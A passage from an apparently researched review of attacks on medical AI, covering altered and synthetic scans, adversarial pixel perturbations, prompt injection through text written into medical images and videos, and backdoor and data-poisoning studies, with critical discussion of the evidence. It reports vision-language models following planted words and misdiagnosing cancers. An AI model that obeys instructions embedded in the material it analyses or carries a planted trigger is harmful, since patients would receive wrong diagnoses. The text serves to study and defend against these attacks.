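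Even without that loss, most alarms would be false if tampering were rare. Lin and colleagues report that at one setting their detector wrongly flagged 12.6% of real videos and missed the same share of edited ones. If 10 of 10,000 consultations had an edited pulse, the detector would catch about 9 of them and also flag more than 1,250 honest patients. A clinic could respond to a flag by measuring the pulse again, but it would hardly have grounds to accuse the patient.

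The strongest defence is to also measure the pulse by contact, because that reading does not depend on the video. This can be done with a finger sensor or a chest electrode, or the patient can count the beats at the wrist for 30 seconds and double the number. The contact reading should cover the same half-minute as the video, since a pulse can change quickly. Hospitals can also compare the two readings to check an rPPG product before they rely on it. Allado, Poussel and colleagues compared camera readings with a standard electrocardiogram in 1,045 patients who had come for a lung function test (*Accurate and Reliable Assessment of Heart Rate in Real-Life Clinical Settings*, 2022).

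How much a contact measurement proves depends on whether the patient might be cheating. The patient's own pulse count will expose an error caused by a lamp, a filter or an outsider who disturbed the video. But a patient who wants to appear ill can also invent the count, and then only a measurement supervised by someone else will help. Contact sensors can be spoofed too. *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) investigates a low-cost liquid-crystal device that imitates a pulse for the optical sensors in commercial and medical products. Such a device would be hard to use if a nurse placed the sensor on the patient's finger and watched the reading.

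## Experiments on scans and X-rays: what altered and synthetic images do to software and radiologists

A doctor who doubts a pulse reading from a video can take the pulse again within a minute, but repeating a CT scan costs far more and gives the patient another dose of radiation, so doctors usually rely on the first scan. If somebody has altered that scan, the patient's treatment may depend on whether a radiologist or a program detects the change.

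Researchers have tested three kinds of change to medical images. An edit adds or removes a finding, such as a tumour. A perturbation changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, but it can reverse a network's answer. The third kind adds words or marks to the image. Other experiments use synthetic images, which a generator produces from scratch and which depict no real patient.

### Adding and removing tumours

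A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections that together show the body in three dimensions. A fake tumour must fit the surrounding tissue in every cross-section, which is hard to do by hand. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, automated this for lung cancer. Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap so that it matches the tissue around it. They trained one network on cubes that contained nodules (small round growths) 10 to 16 millimetres wide, so it fills any gap with a nodule. They trained another on cubes with only tiny, harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. Each network was trained against a second one that learned to distinguish its output from real tissue, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

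Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans, without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them. A program that had won a $1 million competition in lung cancer screening in 2017 analyzed the same scans. The table counts wrong diagnoses by patient and adds up the three radiologists' errors.

| Scans | Radiologists' wrong readings | Program's wrong readings |
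|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Unaltered, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Unaltered, without cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The radiologists made only one mistake on the unaltered scans, so the edits caused the other errors. Mirsky and colleagues removed cancer from the scans of 30 patients, and the program still found it in 4 of them, although they write that the edits fooled the program completely. They give the average success rate for removals as 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. Both figures are higher than the 90% in the table, probably because they are based on nodules rather than patients.

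Reporting a tumour that appears on a scan is the correct reading of the image, so the figures for added tumours don't show that the readers were careless. A more accurate radiologist or program would report these tumours even more reliably. The radiologists judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy (a tissue sample) and that all of them needed follow-up.

The team then told the radiologists about the edits and gave them another 20 scans, five of each type. Added tumours still misled them in 60% of cases according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. For removed tumours, the figures are 87% and 90%. The warning helped somewhat with added tumours, because a suspicious reader can inspect them closely, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that gave several away. It hardly helped with removals, because a reader has no particular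 place to look when the tissue appears healthy. The radiologists also began to suspect genuine findings. With only ten altered scans and three readers, these percentages are imprecise.

Simpler edits were much less convincing. When the team used a basic program to paste ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise texture.

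Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not have changed their results, because the three agreed closely on which scans showed cancer. But that agreement is weak evidence of how well other radiologists would spot an edit. The readers also had no earlier scans or patient history. In a hospital, a large tumour that was absent six months ago might prompt questions, and a biopsy of an invented tumour would find nothing. A removed tumour is more dangerous in this respect, because a clean scan usually ends the investigation. In a separate test, the team intercepted and altered scans on the network of a working hospital.

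### Changes too small to see

Perturbations leave the visible content of the picture alone. They work because a network adds up evidence from thousands of pixels.

Consider a very simple model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is positive where brightness is evidence of disease and negative where it is evidence of health. The sum is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to it multiplies the odds, much as the hospital marker did in the earlier calculation. Someone who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and darken every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. The sum then rises by

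ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the n pixels. Every term is positive, so nothing cancels, and the total grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. If changing any pixel by one grey level (out of 255) moves the sum by only 0.0001, changing all of them in the right direction moves it by 5.02. That multiplies the odds by about 150 and raises a patient's score from 1% to 60%. If the same changes had random directions, most would cancel. The typical total would be 0.0001 × √50,176, or 0.022, and the score would rise from 1% to only about 1.02%. A calculated pattern can therefore mislead this model even though ordinary scanner noise of the same strength is harmless. Averaging makes a faint pulse stand out from camera noise for the same reason.

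Real networks consist largely of parts that are linear over short ranges, so a whole network responds to small changes much as a simple sum would. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute each pixel's weight for a given image, use the weights to change the image slightly, and then compute them again. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the general explanation and reports one of the early medical experiments, on three networks that looked for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma.

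| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacker has the network | Accuracy, attacker has only a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

For the last column, Finlayson and colleagues calculated the changes on a separately trained network and then used them against the original. This works because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. Both networks had the same design, but someone attacking a commercial product might have to guess its design. The original network's confidence scores did not help reveal the attack. On the X-rays, they averaged 96% when most answers were right and 100% when all were wrong.

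Later work found a similar weakness in networks built for a single task. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, changes of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such experiments, that is about one grey level, the same as in the example above. *LatAtk* cites a finding by Ma and colleagues that it takes smaller changes to mislead software on medical images than on ordinary photographs, but that the changes are easy to detect because they extend over large areas outside the lesion.

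Much current pathology software starts from a foundation model, a large network that learns from millions of slide images and turns each new image into a list of numbers. A small classifier then uses these numbers for a specific task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, calculated a single noise pattern that makes the numbers as different as possible from their normal values, and added it to every image. They calculated the pattern using one foundation model, but it also lowered the accuracy of six others. On a collection of tumour images not used in the calculation, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model.

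A fixed pattern is more practical for an attacker than the 2018 method, which required a new calculation for each image, but it has to be stronger. This one changes colour values by up to 20 levels. In the main dataset, the altered images look almost the same as the originals, but the paper mentions clear visual changes in the tumour collection.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to attack because companies do not release the networks behind the largest ones. These chatbots run on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) calculated changes on four public image networks and tested them on six vision-language models. They altered only the backgrounds of 1,000 images, by at most 16 levels. The images included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and skin photographs. Another language model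 then scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores to plausible but wrong diagnoses.

Two open general-purpose models scored 0.79 and 0.75. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from 2025, was more resistant, scoring 0.46 to 0.48, but the open medical model MedVLM-R1 scored 0.39, so keeping a model closed is not the only thing that helps. These scores are not error rates. When Ghosh and colleagues cut the strength of the changes to a quarter, Gemini's score fell only from 0.48 to 0.33. Weak changes may work nearly as well as strong ones, or part of the score may come from mistakes Gemini would also have made on unaltered images.

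In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker altered the image file after the scanner or camera had produced it. Results from one machine may not carry over to another. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, which used images from a single institution, notes that its perturbations depend on the image's grain and texture, which differ between makes of scanner.

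### Words and marks in the picture

Adding text to an image takes no calculation. A vision-language model can read text in pictures, which is useful if a patient uploads a laboratory report, but it cannot reliably tell a hospital's own caption from a false one that somebody added. Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in the material that a model is processing.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used test images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and endoscopy images, skin photographs and tissue slides. The added text was an instruction for the model to describe the organ as healthy.

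| Model | Cancers missed without the text | Cancers missed with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The last column combines three placements of the text: in the image itself, in an image shown just before it, and in the typed question. Tiny or faint lettering, which a person might miss, worked about as well as large lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. This did not solve the problem for three of the four models, as might be expected, since the second copy was given the same text. Instructions to behave ethically reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not help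 the other models.

Newer models did no better in a harsher test. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, showed Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up photographs of 26 harmless moles and 26 melanomas, and asked about each picture three times. The models gave the right diagnosis in 58% to 62% of their answers. When the team added one small word naming the wrong diagnosis to a corner of each picture, two of the models got every answer wrong and GPT-5.4 got 3 of 156 right. Putting the word in the file's metadata, where nobody looking at the picture would see it, had almost the same effect.

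Accuracy near zero shows that these models copied the word, because a confused model would still be right about half the time on this set. They gave the same wrong answer in at least 98% of repeated trials, with no overall loss of stated confidence. Güler and colleagues call their design a worst case because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to name the opposite one. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even on unaltered images, so the experiment is better evidence about how models treat text than about what tampering would do to a competent diagnostic service.

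The same thing happens with video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, showed four models 100 clips of operations and endoscopies and asked about things such as bleeding, polyps and lost surgical needles. With false text on screen throughout the clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text shown only briefly did less harm. False text could make models miss real bleeding or report bleeding where there was none. Asking the models to reason step by step about colour, flow, source and quantity before answering made one model more resistant to the false text and another less resistant.

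All of these experiments used deliberately false text, but ordinary hospital work also puts text in images. Pathologists write on glass slides to mark a suspicious area or note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, in *A pen mark is all you need*, checked at least 100 cases at each of five German institutions and found pen marks on 18% of the slides, two-thirds of which carried readable text. They then gave three of the models above slides with correct labels, false labels or none, and asked about tumour stage, affected lymph nodes or mutations. The models got 84% to 100% of answers right with correct labels and none right with false ones. A watermark from an invented "National Prostate Cancer Center" on a slide of ovarian cancer also usually led to the wrong diagnosis. Telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

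A developer who tests a model on slides that carry a pathologist's notes may be measuring how well it reads handwriting. Trusting the notes is reasonable, since they are usually right, but an honest mistake in a note, or a note about a different piece of tissue on the same slide, would then mislead the model in use.

Text also affects models that do not write answers. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that misleading text reduced accuracy on melanoma by up to 22% in *WhyLesionCLIP*, a network that compares skin photographs with written descriptions of disease. Switching off the parts of the network most responsive to lettering recovered up to 19.3% and raised accuracy on clean images in three of four datasets, which suggests that the network did not need those parts for the diagnosis. This defence requires access to the network's internals, so a hospital that rents a closed model could not apply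 it.

Another idea is to have two programs check each other, but this fails if both read the same false text. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) built such a system for skin photographs. One program finds the five most similar images in a reference collection and takes a majority vote on whether the lesion is cancer. A vision-language model then gives its own answer, and the system raises an alarm if the two disagree. They added faint text that contradicted the true diagnosis and ran the system in two ways.

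| How the system searches for similar images | Both programs wrong, no alarm | Share of faulty cases that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the photograph to the lesion first | 55% of all cases | 29% |
| Uses the whole photograph | 35% of all cases | 57% |

The difference comes from the size of the lettering, because software shrinks the picture before the search. In an example from Paul and colleagues, the letters are about 9 pixels high after cropping but under 3 pixels high in the whole photograph, too small for the search program to read. The second arrangement made more of the errors visible, but it was no more accurate. The figures in the table imply that at least one of the two programs was wrong in roughly 80% of cases under either arrangement. When both programs are wrong, they always agree, because the only possible answers are cancer or not cancer.

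In the same study, neutral text of the same size and faintness did not pull the search towards either diagnosis, and neither did blurring or compression, so the meaning of the words matters, not just the clutter. A screening program could read the text in each image before diagnosis and set aside the few images with diagnostic words, but it would miss marks without words. Finlayson and colleagues also calculated a conspicuous coloured patch that works on any image. It cut accuracy on chest X-rays to 9.7%, even when they had designed it on a substitute network. A person would notice the patch at once, but nobody looks at the images in a fully automatic service.

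They compared it with a patch cut from an ordinary X-ray, which left accuracy on chest X-rays at 92.1% but reduced the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539, close to guessing. Accuracy alone would have hidden this drop, because a network can keep a high accuracy by calling nearly everyone healthy when healthy images greatly outnumber diseased ones.

### Images with no patient behind them

Radiologists can disregard a false caption, but they have no original to compare with a fully synthetic X-ray. A team led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether radiologists can recognise synthetic X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes the study, and Neuroscience News reprints the study's abstract in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

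Seventeen radiologists from six countries took part. The 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, came in two sets. The first had 154 images of various parts of the body, with fakes made by GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The second had 110 chest X-rays, with fakes made by RoentGen, which Stanford researchers built to generate such images. The radiologists began by rating the image quality of the first set and giving diagnoses, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the share of fake images that the radiologists caught.

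Once the team had told them about the fakes, the radiologists sorted the first set with a mean accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reader reached 92% and the worst 58%. On the RoentGen set the mean was 70%. The press release says that individual accuracy on that set ranged from 62% to 78%, but the abstract gives this range as the 95% confidence interval of the mean, so individual readers probably varied more. Years of experience made no difference. Specialists in bones and joints did better than the rest, and many of the team's listed signs of a fake concern bones, such as surfaces that are too smooth, spines that are too straight, and clean fractures that often break only one side of the bone.

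Four language models did the same sorting. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% (57% in the press release). The two best models come from OpenAI, as does ChatGPT, so they may have picked up something typical of the company's images. On the RoentGen images, the models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%.

These numbers measure how well people recognise fakes, not how often they would misdiagnose a patient. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic images. For a synthetic image, an accurate diagnosis presumably means naming the fracture or disease the generator was meant to draw. If someone filed such an image under a real patient's name, a skilled radiologist would tend to report a fracture that the patient does not have. The experiment did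 not test this, and its readers had no patient history or earlier X-rays, whereas a doctor in a clinic can compare old images and examine the patient.

The mix of images was also unrealistic, because half were fake. A hospital archive contains very few fakes or none, so most alarms there would be false even for a reader with good accuracy. The unprompted result is perhaps more informative. Ten of 17 radiologists went through 77 synthetic images and, when asked, reported no suspicion of AI, and a single fake on an ordinary working day would be easier to miss.

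Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh tested a larger group of readers in a study published in *Clinical Radiology* in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that 182 radiologists judged 10 real images and 20 synthetic ones from a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. Their overall accuracy works out at about 78%, compared with 67% for someone who called every image fake.

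Accuracy differed by type of image:

| Type of image | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| CT | 70% |
| MRI | 77% |
| Ultrasound | 88% |
| X-ray | 91% |

AuntMinnie reports that these differences were not statistically significant, although the p-value it quotes, 0.015, is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers may have used a stricter threshold because they made several comparisons. The small number of images is a bigger problem. Thirty images across four types average only seven or eight per type, however many readers take part. The three most convincing fakes were all head CTs, and only 24% of readers recognised the most convincing one as fake. With a few different head scans, the CT result might have been much closer to the others.

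The 91% for X-rays does not contradict the 75% in Tordjman's study, because the fakes came from different generators. Both figures will become outdated as generators improve. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already covers chest X-rays from two newer models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. CT and MRI scans are harder to forge than single images because a radiologist normally scrolls through a stack of cross-sections, and a convincing fake has to be consistent from one to the next. CT-GAN managed this for a small cube of lung inside a real scan. Tordjman expects entire synthetic CT and MRI scans to come next.

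## Experiments on training data: planted examples and synthetic images

Synthetic X-rays and real images with false diagnoses can also end up in training sets, where they can change a model's answers about later patients. Much of the evidence on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of misleading examples in training data, comes from outside medicine. The evidence on synthetic images is more direct, because many engineers add them to medical training sets in good faith and measure the effect.

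### Wrong labels and backdoors

The simplest way to poison a dataset is to attach wrong diagnoses to some of its images. Since a network tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data, the damage depends on which images the attacker picks. If the attacker relabels a random 10% of the sick patients' images as healthy, every score from an ideal network falls to 90% of its correct value. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does not change, but a threshold of 50% now flags only patients whose true risk is above 56%. If the attacker instead relabels 150 of the 200 images that show one rare tumour, the network learns to score that tumour at about 25% and will usually miss it.

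An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner, to falsely labelled training images. The network learns to associate the mark with the false label.

Adding more clean images dilutes random wrong labels, but it may not dilute a backdoor. Suppose the dataset contains k planted images with the trigger, and m correctly labelled images that happen to contain the same pattern. If nothing else in the image matters, an ideal network's score for the attacker's label on such images is

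k / (k + m)

The score does not depend on the total size of the dataset. If the attacker plants 300 images and no other image contains the pattern, the score is 100% whether the dataset has ten thousand images or a million. If the pattern is an ordinary side marker that also appears on 10,000 correctly labelled images, the score is only 3%. A real network must also process enough planted images to learn the connection, and the formula does not give that minimum number.

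An ordinary accuracy test will almost certainly miss a backdoor. If 300 images in a million carry the trigger and the model misreads every one, its accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about three images with the trigger. For a model that is right 90% of the time, chance alone shifts the result by about 0.3 points between test sets of that size. If engineers split a poisoned collection into training and test sets, the planted images in the test set also carry the false label, so the model's wrong answers on them count as correct.

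In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with photographs of street signs. They trained a network to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker, the trigger, on it. On signs without a trigger, the network was less than 1% less accurate than a clean one. They then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs instead of American ones. The backdoor partly survived, and accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

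The second result matters for hospitals that adapt a downloaded model to their own images. Much pathology software adapts foundation models in this way. A hospital could check every image it contributed and still inherit a backdoor from the original developer. Gu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier experiment by Shen and others, in which an attacker who controlled 10% of the training data could make a network misclassify one category 99% of the time. An ordinary test would probably expose that attack, because the network would perform badly across that category.

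### Where the figure of 100 to 500 samples comes from

Abtahi writes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI, whatever the size of the dataset. In the paper's opening example, about 250 planted images in a million cause a radiology program to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The paper is an analysis of published studies, and its claim about 100 to 500 samples rests mainly on five cited works, three of which are about text.

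Two of the three, by Wan and colleagues and by Rando and Tramèr, poisoned language models in the later stages of training. The third, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), is the source for the statement that dataset size does not matter. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each connecting a trigger phrase with gibberish. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

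This is good evidence for text models in that range of sizes. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the training data when they trained an existing chatbot further. But their planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (pieces of words), and there is no obvious way to convert long documents into an equivalent number of X-rays. The preprint of Abtahi's paper, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), refers at this point to "poisoned documents". The published version uses "samples" instead, which makes the finding sound more general than it is.

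For images, the main source is *BadNets*. Abtahi's summary table cites it for medical imaging networks, with 100 to 500 planted images in datasets of 10,000 to a million, and success rates of 70% to 95%. The *BadNets* experiments used handwritten digits and street signs, though the table mentions "some medical imaging datasets" and refers to further works in an appendix. Gu and colleagues also assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, whereas Abtahi's attacker is a hospital employee who can only contribute data. Abtahi cites the fifth work, from 2018, for vision transformers, a type of image network that researchers introduced only in 2020.

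The paper also cites Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, to support counting samples rather than percentages. However, they found that the success of poisoning depends heavily on how researchers set up the test, and that existing methods may not work in realistic settings. These findings are hard to reconcile with a single range of numbers for all of medical imaging.

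Another problem with the opening example is that a demographic group is a poor trigger. Suppose the million images include 1,000 correctly labelled early cancers from that group. If an employee adds 250 more labelled "healthy", 20% of the group's cancers are mislabelled, and an ideal network's score for an obvious cancer in the group falls from nearly 100% to 80%. If the dataset were ten times as large, the same 250 images would be only 2.4% of the group's cancers and the score would hardly change, so here a larger dataset does protect patients. A rare mark would avoid this dilution, but the program would then miss only cancers on scans with that mark, and someone would have to put it there.

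A few hundred planted images may still be enough to compromise a medical model, and the street-sign results are a good reason to guard against this. But the number is a guess until someone measures it on medical images under the conditions Abtahi describes.

Abtahi is more useful on where poisoning would be hard to trace. In federated learning, for example, hospitals train a shared model by exchanging changes to its parameters instead of images, so they cannot inspect the images behind another hospital's suspicious change. In another invented scenario, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted medical histories, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. Automatic note-taking software writes these histories into the records that later models learn from, and privacy law makes it difficult to find such a group by comparing patients' records. The paper estimates, from expert judgement rather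 than measurement, that hospitals would often need 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning.

As a defence, Abtahi proposes MEDLEY, which runs models from different vendors, or older and newer versions of one model, on the same cases and looks for unusual patterns of disagreement, such as a sudden increase for one group of patients. The paper describes these set-ups as unvalidated. They would also work only if the models had been trained on different data. Since public image collections overlap, two vendors may well have trained on the same planted images, and their models would then give the same wrong answer.

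### Generators trained on their own output

Engineers use synthetic images mainly because real ones are scarce, especially for rare diseases, and because privacy rules restrict sharing. The commentary *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…* discusses using synthetic images of bowel polyps to train endoscopists. It warns that using them to train detection software would need much stricter checks, because models might learn from their own artefacts. If nobody marks such images as synthetic, the next image generator may learn from them too.

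He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested the effect of repeatedly training image generators on synthetic images. They trained a generator on 5,534 real chest X-rays, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and used it to produce 5,534 synthetic ones. They then trained a new generator on the synthetic images only, and repeated the process until they had four generations of synthetic X-rays.

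To compare each generation with the real X-rays, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on ordinary photographs turns every image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the FID compares how these are distributed in the two sets. For a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution, it would be

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The full version also accounts for how the features vary together. Identical distributions have a distance of zero, and the second term penalizes a generator whose images are right on average but too similar to each other. The FID rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 51.3, 78.8 and finally 115.9. The images drifted steadily away from real X-rays, but the FID relies on a network trained on photographs, so it doesn't measure whether the drift affected anything a doctor would look for.

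He and colleagues therefore also ran a disease classifier on the synthetic images. Enlarged hearts, collapsed areas of lung and fluid around the lungs remained about as common as before. Pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) became much rarer. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%. The classifier was trained on real X-rays and may miss faint signs in degraded ones, which may explain some of the decline in pneumonia.

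Rare findings can disappear by chance even if generators do not favour typical images. Suppose a finding appears in 5 of the 5,534 real images, and each generator produces it with a probability equal to its frequency in the training images. The number of examples still varies from round to round, and if one round contains none, later generators cannot learn the finding. The calculated chance that it is gone after four rounds is 15%. With 100 initial examples, the chance is practically zero. Pneumonia is too common in a hospital collection to disappear this way, so the generators probably produced too many typical images and too few unusual ones.

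This may explain why adding more synthetic images hardly helped. Larger batches reduce losses by chance, but they don't correct a generator that prefers typical images. In one test, He and colleagues kept the training set at 500 synthetic images in every round. In another, they increased it to 2,500 by the fourth. The final FID was about 192 with the constant number and 172 with the growing one, and in both cases 74% of the images appeared to show men. (These distances are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the FID tends to be higher with fewer images.)

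Mixing in real X-rays worked better, if there were enough of them. The team measured how far the apparent ages of the patients had shifted from the real ones by the fourth generation:

| Real images in each training set | Shift in age |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 7.6 years |

Using 25% real images in the training set did not reduce the shift in ages, and most of the shift remained even with 75%. Adding real images improved image quality more clearly. When the team discarded the worst synthetic images before mixing, a training set with 25% real images gave an FID close to that of an unfiltered set with 50%.

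The main experiment is a worst case, since no real image entered training after the first round. Hospitals keep their old X-rays when a generator produces new ones, and most would also keep adding images of real patients. Even without those additions, a collection that starts with only real images, and in each of four rounds gains as many synthetic images as it started with, is still one-fifth real at the end. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination outside the laboratory may be more gradual. Their result shows the direction of the drift but does not predict its speed in an actual archive.

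They also studied contaminated reports. The labels in many X-ray collections come from radiologists' reports, so errors in the text can become errors in an image classifier's training data. The team trained a program to write reports on 9,781 real X-rays. In later rounds, they used the same X-rays but trained the program on reports that its predecessor had written. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

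Other figures from this experiment contradict one another. In one place, the program's detection of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the share of X-rays on which it reports a pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, while it also calls 95.2% of X-rays normal. Perhaps the second count included phrases such as "no pneumothorax". An overall safety score is described in the text as falling by 70%, but the scores given with the graph, 0.843 and 0.381, amount to a fall of 55%. These conflicts are a reason to treat the 40.3% with caution too, but they do not affect the FID results, which come from a separate experiment.

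The most relevant test for diagnosis is whether synthetic X-rays can train a classifier. He and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones, and tested both on the same 500 real X-rays. The classifiers trained on synthetic X-rays did worse on most conditions, with an AUROC lower by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both fractures and fluid around the lungs. The researchers also compared training on 1,000 real X-rays with training on the same 1,000 plus 4,000 synthetic ones. Adding the synthetic images slightly improved results for some conditions and worsened them for others, with no clear pattern.

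With only 500 test images, the results for individual conditions are uncertain. If 20 of them showed a fracture, an AUROC of about 0.75 would have a standard error of roughly 0.06, so a difference of 0.08 could easily be chance. The labels may also have contributed to the loss. This generator produced X-rays without a diagnosis, so the labels presumably came from software, and the classifiers would have learned the software's mistakes too.

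### A mismatch in fine detail

Synthetic images can look convincing and still differ from real ones in ways that affect a neural network. A Fourier transform can split an image into waves. Broad waves, or low frequencies, make up large shapes such as the heart, while narrow waves, or high frequencies, make up edges, texture and noise. Image generators tend to get the high frequencies wrong.

In a 2026 conference paper, *Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found this mismatch in synthetic brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Each type came from a different generator, so the problem is not specific to one.

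Their chest X-rays show how the mismatch could do harm. The training set had 800 real images of enlarged hearts and 350 of normal ones. The team added synthetic images until there were 1,600 of each, so that the network would not be biased towards diagnosing disease. But if the network can tell synthetic images from real ones by their fine detail, it can learn a separate rate of disease for the real images, 70% of which (800 of 1,150) still show an enlarged heart. It would then start from that rate when classifying a real patient's X-ray, so the bias would remain despite the balancing.

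That cannot be the whole explanation, because with ResNet50, a common network design, the synthetic images did the most harm on the brain scans. There, both the real and the synthetic images were evenly divided between tumours and healthy brains, so a trace of the generator gave no clue to the diagnosis. Synthetic images made up 3,000 of the 5,000 training images, and the network may have adapted to fine detail in them that real scans do not have.

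Liu and colleagues developed a correction with two steps. The first adjusts the high frequencies of each synthetic image to match those of the 200 most similar real images, which distorts the picture. In the second, a network trained only on real images restores the detail. With ResNet50, the accuracy on real test images was as follows:

| Task | Real images only | With synthetic images | With corrected synthetic images |
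|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 78.3% | 72.3% | 84.3% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 79.2% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 79.2% | 78.2% | 83.2% |

The team ran the same comparison with two other network designs, making nine combinations. Uncorrected synthetic images raised accuracy in four, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. Corrected images gave better accuracy than real images alone in all nine. However, the heart test had only 200 images, so its gain of four percentage points amounts to eight patients.

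Liu and colleagues recommend running every image through the correction, including the real ones and the test images, because the processing leaves small traces. They report no result for a network trained only on real images processed the same way, so some of the gain may come from processing the real images. The experiment therefore does not prove that the mismatch caused all of the harm.

Engineers have long made extra training examples by slightly altering real images, for instance by rotating them or changing the contrast, which takes fewer resources than generating synthetic ones. AutoAugment, an automated version of this method, gave better accuracy than uncorrected synthetic images in seven of the nine combinations. A study that compares synthetic images only with no augmentation can therefore overstate their usefulness.

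### Adding synthetic images and replacing real ones

A much larger body of research gives a more favourable picture. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. When researchers added synthetic images to real ones, most measures improved:

| Measure | Median change |
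|---|---|
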